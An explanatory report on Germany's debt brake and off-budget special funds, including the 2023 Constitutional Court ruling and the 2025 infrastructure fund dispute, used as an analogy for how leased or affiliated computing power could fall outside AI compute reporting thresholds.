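# Germany's off-budget special funds and the risk that leased or affiliated computing power escapes AI reporting thresholds

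## What the German debt brake and AI compute thresholds count

The debt brake (*Schuldenbremse*) is a limit on government borrowing set by Germany's constitution, the Basic Law. It first applied to the 2011 federal budget. Besides the core budget, which parliament debates and passes each year, the federal government keeps special funds with their own legal basis and accounts. German governments have borrowed large sums for these funds while formally respecting the debt brake. *The growing significance of central government's off-budget entities*, a June 2023 report by Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, put the room for deficits outside the core budget at around €400 billion for 2023 and the years after it. The debt brake's standard limit for 2023 was €13 billion.

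Laws on artificial intelligence now contain numerical limits too. They impose duties, such as reporting to a regulator, above set amounts of computing power, or "compute". Developers, the companies that train AI models, often rent their computers from compute providers, or hold them through subsidiaries and companies set up to finance a single data centre. A numerical limit applies only to what falls inside its perimeter, meaning the entities, assets and transactions that count towards it. If the perimeter of an AI law excludes rented or affiliated computers, a developer could train a very large model without incurring any of these duties.

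### The debt brake

Article 109 of the Basic Law obliges the federal government and the states to balance their budgets, in principle, without borrowing. Under Article 115, the federal government meets this obligation if it borrows no more than 0.35% of gross domestic product (GDP) in a year. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 November 2023* (2023) describes this as a general ban on new structural debt. "Structural" means adjusted for the economic cycle, so the government may borrow more in a slump and must borrow less in a boom.

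Two further adjustments affect how much the government can actually borrow. Under Article 115, a federal law adjusts the figures for financial transactions, such as loans the government makes, because a loan swaps money for a claim to get it back. And since March 2025, spending above 1% of GDP on defence, civil protection, the intelligence services, the security of information systems and aid to states under unlawful attack no longer counts towards the limit, according to the English text in the Stability Council's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (the council is the joint federal and state body that supervises budgets). In an economy with a GDP of €4 trillion, roughly Germany's size, the standard limit is €14 billion. If the government spends 2% of GDP, or €80 billion, on defence and the other listed purposes, it can borrow another €40 billion for them without using any of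 the €14 billion.

The debt brake also has an emergency clause. In a natural disaster or an unusual emergency that is beyond the government's control and seriously harms the state's finances, a majority of all members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, can vote to exceed the limit. The vote must come with a repayment plan, and the government must repay "within an appropriate period of time", which can be long. The Bundesbank reported that, by mid-2023, parliament had scheduled repayment of the pandemic loans for 2028 to 2058.

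### What a special fund is in law

The federal administration's budget rules define a special fund as a separate but legally dependent part of the federal government's assets, created by or under a law to serve a particular federal task. Kasseckert quotes this definition in *Sondervermögen des Bundes*, an August 2022 paper for the research institute of the German taxpayers' association, and calls the name a euphemism in most cases. *Sondervermögen* means "special assets", but many of these funds consist mainly of new debt or permission to borrow.

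A special fund is "legally dependent", meaning that it is not a legal person separate from the federal government. According to the Bundesbank, the debt brake therefore usually does apply to it, even though such funds are sometimes described as shadow budgets. The debt brake does not cover entities with their own legal personality, such as Autobahn GmbH, the federal motorway company, even where statisticians class them as part of government.

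What a special fund does escape is the ordinary budget. Article 110 of the Basic Law requires the core budget to show only the transfers into and out of a special fund, as Kasseckert explains, so the fund's own income and spending over the year need not appear there. Some funds can also borrow for themselves. Kasseckert counted 28 active federal special funds in 2022 and found that five had that power. The rest lived on grants from the core budget or on other income, such as the sale of emission permits. (Even the number of funds depends on who is counting. Clean Energy Wire's *Q&A* on the infrastructure fund of 2025 calls it the 27th in modern Germany.)

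Before 2011 parliament could exempt a special fund from the old borrowing limit by ordinary law, and it did so after reunification and again after the 2008 financial crisis. The debt brake ended that practice for new funds, though permissions to borrow that already existed at the end of 2010 stayed valid. Since then, large exceptions have needed either the emergency clause or a constitutional amendment, which takes two thirds of the votes in both chambers. In 2022 parliament used the emergency clause to let a fund for energy assistance borrow €200 billion, and it amended the Basic Law to exempt a €100 billion fund for the armed forces. The *Law amending the Basic Law (Articles 109, 115 and 143h)* (2025) exempted a fund of up to €500 billion for infrastructure and climate neutrality. These exceptions were public decisions with stated amounts, whereas changes in how ordinary transfers to a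 fund count are much harder to see.

### Operations, and operations per second

Computing power has two common measures with similar abbreviations, FLOP and FLOP/s. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run, the process in which a model learns from data. FLOP/s means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip, or of a cluster of chips working together. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s the car's speed.

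Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, work through an example with the A100, an older AI chip from the manufacturer Nvidia. It can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Over a week of 604,800 seconds, that makes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP:

total operations = number of chips × operations per second × seconds of running time

The EU's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If A100 chips ran at their full rated speed, which they do not reach in real training runs, one developer could get to the threshold in a week with about 53,000 of them, and another could get there in a year with about 1,000. A rule about total operations would treat the two developers alike, but a rule about speed might cover only the first, whose cluster is some fifty times as fast.

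Even the total depends on what is counted. When Heim and Koessler wrote, there was no standard method of measuring it. They would count only pre-training, the large first run in which a model learns from a broad mass of data. The preamble to the EU's act also includes the operations a developer spends on generating artificial training data and on fine-tuning, the later and narrower training that adapts a model. Heim and Koessler thought the choice made little difference, since fine-tuning usually took around 1% of the operations of pre-training, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Those ratios describe models from 2024 and before, and the gap between the two counts will widen if later training stages grow.

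### Four kinds of AI rule

A *training-run threshold* applies to the total number of operations used to train one model. A developer may legally cross it but must then take steps such as notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents. Heim and Koessler defend this kind of threshold as a first filter. Training compute is only a rough guide to risk, but it is easy to calculate, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a compute provider can check it from outside. They argue that training compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must take.

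A *capacity threshold* depends on the speed of a computing cluster, so possessing the cluster triggers the duty, whether or not anyone uses it. The US executive order of October 2023 on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, contained a capacity threshold alongside its training-run threshold. This threshold, too, triggered only a duty to report. Heim and Koessler point out that the same cluster can train models or run finished ones for customers.

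A *test of company size* looks at money, usually revenue or spending, and picks out which developers a law covers. It demands nothing on its own. SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026, shows how such a test works. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, it would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the past twelve months and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. (They support the bill and advised one of its sponsors.)

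The same bill also contains the fourth kind of rule, a *cap on use*, which would forbid a covered developer from devoting more than a set percentage of its computing power to frontier AI research and development. The bill does not yet specify the percentage.

A developer that stays outside the perimeter of a threshold avoids the cost of compliance and keeps its plans private. Staying outside the perimeter of a cap could be worth much more, because it lets the developer do research that the cap would otherwise forbid. But if the cap limits research as a share of total computing power, a wider perimeter can benefit the developer. Suppose a developer uses 60 of its 100 units of computing power for research. If it may count an affiliate that uses 50 units to serve customers, the research share falls from 60% to 40%, even though the amount of research hasn't changed.

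### Leases, subsidiaries and affiliates

A *lease* is a contract that lets one party use an asset, such as another firm's computers, for a time in return for payment, while the other party still owns it. A *subsidiary* is a company that another company, its parent, controls, usually by holding most of the votes. *Affiliate* is a broader term for any entity that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, so two subsidiaries of one parent are affiliates of each other.

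A *special-purpose vehicle* is a company that investors set up to own and finance one asset or project, such as a data centre. It borrows in its own name, and the firm that uses the data centre may be only a part-owner and a tenant. *Consolidation* means reporting a group of entities as if they were one. Accountants add up the assets and debts of the parent and its subsidiaries and cancel whatever the members owe each other. They use tests of control to decide whether a vehicle belongs in the group and separate tests to decide how to treat a lease, and none of these tests depends on how many operations the chips perform.

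### Three questions about any limit

**What quantity does the rule measure?** The debt brake limits borrowing, adjusted for the economic cycle, financial transactions and defence, but it does not limit spending itself. AI rules may measure operations, operations per second, dollars or a percentage. The measured quantity can also be a poor proxy for what lawmakers care about. The law journal article cites research in which better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, so a developer may fall below a threshold because it needs fewer operations. This weakness of compute thresholds is separate from the problem of computing power that is used but not counted.

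**Whose quantity counts?** The debt brake covers the core budget and, usually, the special funds, but not Autobahn GmbH. An AI rule has to settle whether a developer's total includes its affiliates' computing power, and whether rented chips count toward the tenant's total, the owner's or both. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half on its own chips and half on rented ones. If the rule counts every operation that goes into the model, the run exceeds a threshold of 10²⁵. If it counts only operations on chips the developer owns, the total is 0.6 × 10²⁵ and no duty arises. A capacity threshold is easier to avoid by dividing chips this way, because it applies to whoever has the cluster.

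In early 2022, the German parliament changed when money moved into a special fund counts towards the debt brake. Under the old rules, it counted when the fund spent it. In 2020, for example, the core budget granted €28 billion to the federal climate fund, which put the money in reserve. The Bundesbank explains that the grant had no effect on the debt brake at the time because the fund's surplus cancelled out the core budget's borrowing. Under the new rules, the transfer counts immediately and the later spending does not. In a normal year, this is if anything stricter. But when the emergency clause has lifted the limit, the government can borrow to fill a fund without breaching the debt brake, and the fund can spend the money in later years without it counting then. The government moved €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into the climate fund this way, but the Constitutional Court struck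 down the transfer in 2023.

AI rules must also set a date for when the duty to report begins. It can begin when a developer plans a training run, when the computing power used so far crosses the threshold, or when the finished model goes on sale. A test based on twelve months of spending can miss a company that grew large only last month.

The analogy between public debt and computing power may be weak. The debt brake is a ceiling, and among the AI rules only the cap on use closely resembles it. German lawmakers also wrote the exceptions to their own limit, whereas a developer can only arrange its contracts and companies around a limit set by others. Developers also rent computers for ordinary business reasons, such as getting chips sooner or sparing their own capital, so an arrangement that lowers the count need not be an attempt at evasion. The analogy holds for a particular AI rule only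 if changing who owns the chips would change the count, even though the chips do the same work for the same developer.

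## The Climate and Transformation Fund and the 2023 constitutional ruling

Parliament first authorized the climate fund's €60 billion as borrowing for the pandemic. The original 2021 budget allowed the government to borrow about €180 billion. On 23 April 2021, parliament again declared the pandemic an unusual emergency, which lifted the debt brake's limit for the year. A supplementary budget in June then raised the total to about €240 billion. Over the following months, it became clear that the government would not need the extra €60 billion.

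By December Germany had a new coalition government of Social Democrats, Greens and liberal Free Democrats. It wanted to spend heavily on climate protection. But it had also agreed to comply with the debt brake again from 2023 without raising taxes, according to a briefing by the FDP-Fraktion (2021), the Free Democrats' group in parliament. These aims would be much easier to reconcile if money approved in an emergency year could pay for climate spending in 2023 and after.

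### How the €60 billion moved

On 13 December 2021 the federal government (Bundesregierung) sent parliament a second supplementary budget for that year. The bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die Feststellung eines Zweiten Nachtrags zum Bundeshaushaltsplan* (Bundesregierung, 2021), raised the core budget's €2.5 billion grant to the Energy and Climate Fund by €60 billion. Parliament renamed the fund the Climate and Transformation Fund in 2022. To balance the grant, the government entered €25 billion of unspecified extra revenue and €35 billion of unspecified savings, which together represented the borrowing it had not needed.

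The permission to borrow stayed at €240 billion, so the Free Democrats could promise no debt in 2021 beyond what the previous government had approved. This was accurate, but about €60 billion of that permission would have gone unused without the bill.

The fund received no cash. The federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof (2022), told parliament's budget committee that a fund of this kind, which cannot itself borrow, has neither assets nor debts and only manages permissions to spend. Its "reserve" is a promise that the government will borrow later. The audit office estimated that the transfer would raise the climate fund's reserve from €31.5 billion at the start of 2021 to more than €90 billion, before any spending during the year. The Bundesregierung wrote in the bill that the borrowing would take place only in later years, and that it already needed all its resources to get back under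 the regular limit from 2023.

### Counting the transfer instead of the spending

This plan would have failed under the accounting rules of the time. A Bundestag paper of April 2021, on the budget that first authorised the €60 billion, still added the special funds' yearly balances to the core budget's borrowing, so a grant counted as borrowing only when the fund spent it. In the December bill, the government instead counted the core budget's transfers to the funds.

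The table shows how the €60 billion appears under each method. In this simplified example, the fund spends €20 billion a year from 2023 to 2025. All sums are in billions of euros.

| Year | Debt limit, as planned in early 2022 | Fund spends | Counts under old method | Counts under new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | lifted | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 2022 | lifted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | in force | 20 | 20 | 0 |
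| 2024 | in force | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 2025 | in force | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Both methods count the full €60 billion, but in different years. Under the old method, the climate fund alone would have exceeded the debt brake's standard 2023 limit of €13 billion. The new method counts the whole sum in a year without a limit. The old method also tracks actual debt more closely, since the government borrows from investors when the fund pays its bills.

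The federal government gave two technical reasons for the change. First, the old method required officials to forecast each fund's balance when drawing up a budget, and the forecasts had often been wrong. Second, the core budget already booked payments into its own reserve as soon as it made them, and the government argued that the funds should do the same.

The Bundesbank's *Zur zunehmenden Bedeutung der Extrahaushalte des Bundes*, the German text of its June 2023 report, found that some funds, including the climate fund, departed from their spending plans systematically and by large amounts. This forecasting problem is a reason to correct the count at the end of the year, but the government stopped counting the balances altogether. The comparison with the core budget is an even weaker argument. The Bundesrechnungshof pointed out that the core budget's €48.2 billion reserve came entirely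 from surpluses between 2015 and 2019, whereas the climate fund's reserve came almost entirely from emergency loans.

The government also applied the new method retroactively. This raised the amount by which borrowing in 2020 had exceeded the limit from €41.9 billion to €69.6 billion, because money the funds had put aside that year now counted. In return, the funds could spend those reserves without affecting the limit.

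An AI law could have the same gap if it counted rented computing power in the year a developer signs the lease. A developer could then sign long leases just before the law took effect and run the chips for years afterwards without any of that use counting.

### The judgment of 15 November 2023

Parliament passed the supplementary budget on 27 January 2022, and 197 members of the conservative opposition, the CDU/CSU, challenged it in the Federal Constitutional Court that spring. The legal risk was known before the vote. Three months earlier, the constitutional court of the state of Hesse, the Staatsgerichtshof, had ruled on a similar pandemic fund. The headnotes to that judgment, *Leitsätze zum Urteil des Staatsgerichtshofes vom 27. Oktober 2021* (2021), state that such funds are lawful only under strict conditions. In early January, the Bundesrechnungshof told the budget committee that the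 bill was constitutionally doubtful and named all the defects on which the Federal Constitutional Court would later rely.

*The Debt Brake as a Means of Intertemporally Safeguarding Freedom*, by the legal scholar Waldhoff, describes the November 2023 ruling as the court's first authoritative interpretation of the debt brake. The court declared the whole act void on three grounds, and Clean Energy Wire reported that each would have been enough by itself.

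The Federal Constitutional Court did not doubt that the pandemic was an emergency, but it found the required link between the emergency and the spending missing. It held that the government may borrow above the limit only to deal with the emergency that parliament has declared. The Basic Law does not state this requirement outright. The judges derived it partly from the word "for" in Article 109, which allows exceptions "for natural disasters or unusual emergency situations", and partly from the reasoning that an exception without such a link would have no bounds. They ruled out borrowing for general policies that a government adopts because the suspended limit "appears to present a favourable opportunity".

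Parliament has wide discretion here, and the court checks only whether its reasoning is plausible and tenable. However, that discretion shrinks the longer a crisis lasts and the more often parliament uses the emergency clause. By early 2022 the pandemic was almost two years old. The government argued that public money for buildings, clean transport, industry and energy supply would set off private investment that the pandemic had held back. The judges found this argument insufficient. The government had not explained what the climate fund had done with its earlier pandemic grant, or why the €60 billion, supposedly essential in April 2021, had gone unused. The fund dated from 2010, and its programmes had not prevented or limited the effects of the crisis.

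The Bundesrechnungshof had objected that the pandemic had touched almost every area of policy, so the government could use emergency loans for nearly anything if it only had to assert a connection to the pandemic.

**Emergency permission to borrow applies to a single year.** This part of the judgment matters most for the booking change. The debt brake sets a limit for each year, and the Federal Constitutional Court concluded that an exception to it must also apply year by year. If parliament authorises emergency borrowing for 2021, the government must take out the loans in 2021, because that is when it needs the money for the emergency. Any permission it has not used by 31 December expires. Ordinary permissions to borrow can last somewhat longer, but no law extends emergency permissions in the same way.

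Putting the money in a special fund does not change how the debt brake applies. The court held that the core budget and legally dependent funds "must be considered as a single unit" for this purpose, whatever the accounting procedure, and parliament has no discretion on this point. Otherwise a government could authorise far more borrowing than it needed in an emergency year, "save up" the surplus in a fund and spend it freely once the limit applied again.

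A compute threshold would need a similar rule that treats a developer and its affiliates as one. The German judges could infer their rule from the purpose and history of the debt brake, because the 2009 reform had deliberately removed an older power to exempt special funds. A regulator applying a new AI statute may have no such history, so the statute itself would have to include the rule.

**Parliament adopted the supplementary budget too late.** Article 110 requires parliament to pass the budget before the year begins. A supplementary budget can't meet that deadline, but the court decided that parliament must at least adopt it before the year ends, because a budget is a plan. Parliament adopted this one on 27 January 2022, after the 2021 budget year had ended, and backdating the act to 1 January 2021 did not fix the violation.

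### The government's defence

The government argued that the pandemic's exceptional global scale and uncertainty called for financing over several years. It said companies would not build cleaner factories unless they were assured of future public support, so it needed money to back commitments due in later years. It had also pointed out in the bill that the Basic Law contains no rule for returning from an emergency to the regular borrowing limit. In its view, the drop in permitted borrowing would be a "cliff edge", and nothing in the constitution forbade using reserves to soften it.

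The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the pandemic was extraordinary but found no exception for it in the rules on timing. If the emergency or its effects continued, parliament could declare an emergency again each year and borrow what that year required. The government could have given investors certainty, with some delay, by putting the measures into the 2022 budget, which it was already preparing. The government also argued that the late vote had probably not harmed parliament's budget rights, but the judges answered that a budget adopted after the year's end can no longer guide that year's finances.

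A yearly vote cannot fully replace a fund that already has permission to borrow, because a later parliament can vote no. The yearly rule protects that freedom by stopping one parliament from limiting the next one's choices. For the coalition, yearly emergency declarations would also have meant admitting that it was not keeping to the regular borrowing limit from 2023. Each declaration would have needed its own evidence of a link to the pandemic, and for climate spending that evidence would have become harder to find every year. The Bundesrechnungshof regarded climate change as a permanent challenge that the state must finance through lasting means.

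### The 2023 and 2024 budgets

The climate fund lost €60 billion of its reserve. On the day of the ruling, IHK (2023), the chamber of industry and commerce, listed programmes now in doubt, including €12.6 billion for renewable electricity, €4.7 billion for electric vehicles and charging points, and €4 billion each for railways and semiconductor production. But the fund kept spending, and in its *Monthly Report* (2024) for February, the Bundesbank expected the fund's deficit to grow that year.

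The larger problem was the principle behind the ruling. If loans count in the year the government takes them out, then the reserves of many other funds no longer kept their spending outside the limit. The Bundesrechnungshof (2023) redid the calculation for the 2023 budget and the government's draft for 2024, with these results in billions of euros:

| | 2023 | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing shown in the core budget | 45.6 | 16.6 |
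| Net addition for funds that cannot borrow for themselves | 15.8 | 34.6 |
| Energy assistance fund | 123.0 | 13.9 |
| Total | 184.4 | 65.1 |
| Permitted under the debt brake | 45.6 | 16.6 |
| Excess | 138.8 | 48.5 |

These are planned figures, and the audit office expected the energy fund to borrow less in 2023 than planned. Even without that fund, the plans exceeded the 2023 limit by €15.8 billion.

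In 2022, parliament allowed the energy fund to borrow €200 billion to cushion high energy prices, but the fund spent only about €30 billion that year. To assign the remaining €170 billion to 2022 as well, the finance ministry created a new type of federal bond. According to the Bundesrechnungshof, these bonds never left the federal government's own hands and raised no cash. The government raised the money in 2023 with ordinary bonds. After the ruling, the 2022 permission could no longer cover those loans.

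In late November 2023 the government told the Bundestag that the judgment had created "a new reality" for present and future governments, and that many states had used special funds in much the same way. It then proposed a supplementary budget for 2023 and a new emergency declaration covering €44.8 billion: €43.2 billion for the energy fund, which would close at the end of the year, and €1.6 billion for a fund to repair flood damage from 2021. Bavaria's constitutional court has since applied the judgment's test of a causal link to that state's emergency clause.

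This time the supplementary budget was due to take effect before the end of the year. Even so, the Bundesrechnungshof (2023) called the 2023 budget constitutionally "extremely problematic". Almost all the loans had probably been taken out already, so a declaration would come too late for its purpose, which is to alert parliament before it exceeds the borrowing limit. The office conceded to the government that parliament had believed at the time that no new declaration was necessary.

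The government and the Bundesrechnungshof also disagreed about how far the ruling reached. The government left seven other funds, including the climate fund, out of its calculation because it said the legal consequences for them were not yet clear. The Bundesrechnungshof considered the judgment unambiguous and found that borrowing was still €14.3 billion over the limit once it added them. The audit office has the better case on the text of the judgment, because the court's statement about a single unit covers all legally dependent funds and makes no exception for existing reserves. The Bundesbank's 2024 report *Public finances* concluded that after the ruling the debt brake "now applies more consistently again".

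### What remained lawful

The judgment still allows special funds, and parliament may still exceed the borrowing limit by any amount that it can plausibly connect to an emergency. The Federal Constitutional Court refused to test whether the borrowing is proportionate and left the choice between reserves, taxes, cuts and debt to parliament. The audit office had been stricter, wanting the government to spend its €48.2 billion reserve before turning to emergency loans. The borrowed money can also go towards the indirect effects of a crisis, and parliament can declare an emergency several years running if it gives fuller reasons each time.

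The ruling did not affect funds whose borrowing has its own basis in the constitution. The most important is the €100 billion fund for the armed forces, whose loans are exempt from the debt brake under Article 87a of the Basic Law. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the states, approved the fund on 10 June 2022, as Kasseckert records. Some others are older funds that already had permission to borrow when the debt brake took effect.

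The armed forces fund and the energy fund both received permission in 2022 to borrow for themselves. But the energy fund's permission depended on an emergency declaration for a single year, so the unused part expired. The armed forces fund has an exemption from the debt brake for a total sum, which the government can draw on over several years. The Bundesbank's *Public finances* (August 2024) reported that the government expected this fund to run a deficit of about 0.5% of GDP in 2025. The fund alone would then borrow more than the 0.35% of GDP that the debt brake allows the whole federal government in a normal year. In March 2025 parliament amended the constitution again, this time for the €500 billion infrastructure fund.

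## The 500 billion euro infrastructure fund and the dispute over new investment

The Bundestag passed the constitutional amendment on 18 March 2025. The CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats, who had not yet agreed on a coalition under Friedrich Merz, needed the Greens' help, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Economists, business leaders warn of misuse one year after Germany adopted €500bn*.

The amendment loosened the debt brake in three ways, according to *Harnessing the opportunities of the fiscal package* (2025) by the German Council of Economic Experts, a panel of economists with a legal mandate to assess the economy. It exempts defence spending above 1% of GDP and allows the states to borrow 0.35% of GDP a year, or around €15 billion according to Hentze (2026). The third change is the €500 billion Special Fund for Infrastructure and Climate Neutrality, which runs for twelve years. The fund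 provides €300 billion for federal investment, €100 billion for the states and their municipalities, and €100 billion for the Climate and Transformation Fund, which lost €60 billion in 2023.

The main complaint about the infrastructure fund, whose right to borrow is undisputed, is that it can replace spending from the core budget. Suppose the government planned to spend €5 billion from the core budget on a railway line but pays for it from the fund instead. The railway gets the same €5 billion, and the core budget has €5 billion free for pensions or tax cuts. The government has in effect borrowed for those without the debt brake applying.

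As a safeguard, Parliament required in Article 143h of the Basic Law that the fund pay only for additional investment, a requirement known as additionality. In ordinary speech, "additional" means that the investment would not have happened otherwise, but the law uses a different test.

### The 10% test

Article 143h has its own definition of additionality, which depends on how much the core budget invests, as parliament's research service points out (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2025). The act that set up the fund puts the minimum at 10% of adjusted spending, and the federal government may use the fund in any year the core budget meets it.

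"Adjusted" means that the calculation excludes financial transactions, such as loans and share purchases, and also excludes spending under the defence exemption from the total. According to the German Council of Economic Experts' *Improving the additionality and investment orientation of the special fund* (2025), the 2025 core budget included €62.7 billion of planned investment, of which €17.3 billion was financial transactions, and total spending was €503 billion before the adjustments and €454 billion after them.

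(62.7 − 17.3) ÷ 454 = 45.4 ÷ 454 = 10.0%

So the government met the required investment ratio with nothing to spare, and only because it treated defence inconsistently. It counted investment under the defence exemption in the numerator but left the same spending out of the denominator. The council puts the value of this mismatch at €2.3 billion. Without it, the ratio would have been about 9.5%.

The threshold is also low. According to the Bundesbank's *Government investment* (2026), the ratio was just over 11% in 2024, before the fund existed. The government could therefore move about €5 billion of investment a year from the core budget to the fund and still meet it. The budget rules also count payments on guarantees and development aid as investment, so if these rise, the government can move more spending on railways and roads out of the core budget.

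The test applies to planned investment, so a government could meet the target by budgeting for projects it does not expect to build. The council notes that federal budgets have regularly left €17 billion to €20 billion a year unspent in areas such as digitalisation, research and climate protection, because construction needs permits and contracts that take longer than expected. In 2025 the government planned to invest €45.4 billion through the core budget but invested only €39.2 billion, according to Rietzler (2026), *Das Sondervermögen für Infrastruktur und Klimaneutralität (SVIK)*. That is 8.6% of the budget's planned total of €454 billion.

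The other €200 billion has even less protection. According to the Bundesbank, the states explicitly refused to commit to additional investment in return for their share. The climate fund has no additionality test of its own either. It receives €10 billion a year from the infrastructure fund, but some of its spending does not add to the country's infrastructure. In 2025 it took on a €3.5 billion gas storage levy, and for 2026 the government decided that it should pay €6.5 billion to hold down electricity grid charges.

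A limit set as a percentage works only if the numerator and denominator have the same scope. This would also be true of a cap on AI research as a percentage of a developer's computing power. Separately, developers might be tempted to relabel research as something else.

Since the law defines additionality by this ratio, a government can replace core-budget spending on a large scale without breaking the law. The Bundesbank said its criticism was economic and did not question the legality of the government's approach. However, a legal opinion published by the Greens' parliamentary group (Grüne Bundestagsfraktion) makes a narrower legal complaint, finding fairly clear violations where the fund pays for things that are not investment. The Bundesbank counts about €2 billion a year of such current spending, including the running of digital services and fees for liquefied gas terminals. The Greens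 and the far-right AfD have threatened to go to the Constitutional Court, according to DW's *Germany's finance minister rejects money-misuse accusations* (2026).

### Rail moves out of the core budget

The railways are the clearest case of substitution. Rail funding in the core budget's transport budget fell from €16.1 billion in 2024 to €2.6 billion in 2026, even though total federal investment in rail is around €22 billion. These figures come from *The hassle with the special fund in Germany* by Dorffmeister, who covers construction at the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich.

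The infrastructure fund supplies most of the difference, with €18.8 billion planned for rail in 2026. About €13.5 billion of that replaces money that the core budget provided two years earlier. At most €6 billion is new, and some of the increase might have come without the fund, since the government's earlier financial plan already included almost €18 billion for rail in 2027.

The German Council of Economic Experts compared the same budget line with the previous government's plans instead of with 2024. On that basis, rail spending in the core budget was €5.7 billion below those plans in 2025 and €8.2 billion below them in 2026, which freed €13.9 billion for other uses. Both comparisons show a cut, but the Council's figure for 2026 is much smaller than Dorffmeister's figures suggest.

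### How ifo arrived at 95%

In March 2026, a year after the amendment, ifo reported that 95% of the fund's new debt in 2025 had gone to other purposes. Its method was to add up all federal investment, whichever pot paid for it, and compare the total with the year before. Rietzler, who heads tax and fiscal policy at the IMK, an institute close to the trade unions, breaks the same totals down as follows, in billions of euros and without loans or purchases of shares:

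| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core budget | 50.8 | 39.2 | −11.6 |
| Climate fund | 17.8 | 17.4 | −0.4 |
| Infrastructure fund | – | 13.3 | +13.3 |
| Total | 68.6 | 69.9 | +1.3 |

The infrastructure fund had borrowed €24.3 billion, and investment rose by €1.3 billion. The other €23 billion is 95% of the borrowing.

Even the €1.3 billion figure overstates the growth in investment, because it isn't adjusted for inflation. Investment rose by 1.9%, while the prices of public investment rose by an average of 3.7% a year between 2015 and 2025, according to Rietzler. If prices rose at a similar rate in 2025, the federal government invested less in real terms than before the fund existed.

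The industry-funded German Economic Institute (IW) published its own figure of 86% at the same time. *Sondervermögen* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that the institute found €12 billion of replaced core-budget spending and €2 billion of extra investment. These rounded numbers are consistent with the 86% figure, since 12 ÷ (12 + 2) ≈ 86%. On this reading, IW looked at the money the fund had invested, whereas ifo looked at all the fund's borrowing.

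The fund did not spend everything it borrowed. Rietzler treats €8.6 billion of the €24.3 billion borrowed as left over, nearly all of it the states' allocation for 2025, which was not paid out that year. Subtracting this €8.6 billion and the €1.3 billion of extra investment leaves €14.4 billion, or 59% of the borrowing, that the government had in effect already used for something else. The estimate in ifo's own study is also more cautious than the study's headline. Höslinger and Lay (2026), in *Monitoring der Investitionen des Bundes*, put the misused share at "at least three quarters" and expect it could be lower in later years.

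The 95% figure is the share of the debt that had not yet led to extra investment by the end of the year. The 59% figure is a better estimate of how much the government diverted, since the states may still build something with their money. But an institute close to the unions, an institute funded by industry, and ifo all agree that very little of the first year's borrowing became new investment.

### The finance ministry's reply

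Finance minister Lars Klingbeil, a Social Democrat, replied that the fund's loans had gone only into infrastructure, as the law requires. That claim is compatible with the criticism, because the fund can spend all its money on railways while the core budget stops funding them. The ministry also said that federal investment had risen by 17% in 2025, to €87 billion, and accused the institutes of inappropriate comparisons.

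The rises of 17% and 1.9% seem to come from different definitions of investment. If loans and share purchases are included, investment by the core budget and the climate fund was €74.5 billion in 2024 by the council's figures, and €87 billion is 17% more than that. These financial transactions rose from about €6 billion in 2024 to about €17 billion in 2025. Some may well pay for new track, since the 2025 plan included €8.5 billion of new capital for the state railway company, Deutsche Bahn. But the plan also included loans of €2.3 billion each to the Federal Employment Agency and the Health Fund, neither of which builds infrastructure. The 10% test, which the ministry cites in its defence, excludes all of these transactions.

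The ministry's stronger argument is that federal investment would have fallen without the fund. Its chief economist, Armin Steinbach, argued this in a newspaper article in April 2026, summarised in Brussels Signal's *German Government denies it misspent 95 per cent of record investment package* (2026). The previous government had planned a lot of investment but had not found all the money for it, and Steinbach argues that its successor would have had to cut investment under the old debt brake. The fund may therefore be saving projects from the old plan that would otherwise have been dropped. Grave, Steinbach and Treuer later calculated in *Zusätzlichkeit der Investitionen des Bundes aus dem SVIK aus finanzpolitischer Sicht* (2026) that €168.3 billion of the €176.9 billion of federal investment planned from the fund up to 2028, or 95%, is additional in this sense.

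The argument is right that the previous government's plan was not fully funded. The council agrees, and the Bundesbank rejects that plan as a yardstick for 2025 because the old coalition could no longer agree on a budget that autumn. But the assumption that the savings would have fallen so heavily on investment is weak. Veronika Grimm, a member of the council, points out that investment's share of federal spending did not fall on average in Germany's earlier periods of budget cuts. The present coalition also found money for new commitments, such as higher pensions for mothers at €4.9 billion a year and a lower tax on restaurant meals at up to €4 billion. Without the fund, a government could have dropped these before cancelling railway lines.

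This baseline is also odd as a general test, because the worse the finances a government inherits, the more of its spending counts as "additional", even if the country ends up investing no more than before.

### How far the baseline decides the result

The estimates cover different years and different parts of the fund, so they are not strictly comparable. Together, they still give a sense of how much depends on the baseline.

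| Estimate | Compared with | Years | Additional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ifo, as reported by Clean Energy Wire | Actual investment in 2024 | 2025, actual | 5% of all borrowing |
| Bundesbank | 2024 investment as a share of GDP | 2025 and 2026, planned | about 7% and 27% of all borrowing |
| German Council of Economic Experts | Previous government's plan | 2025 and 2026, planned | 8% and 45% of the federal part |
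| Rietzler | 2024 investment as a share of GDP | Plans to 2030 | under 50% |
| Rietzler | Average share of GDP, 2022 to 2024 | Plans to 2030 | under 60% |
| Grave and colleagues | Previous plan after assumed savings | Plans to 2028 | 95% of the federal part |

(The Bundesbank gives amounts, €2.5 billion and €16 billion, which the table divides by the fund's planned spending of €37.2 billion and €58.9 billion.)

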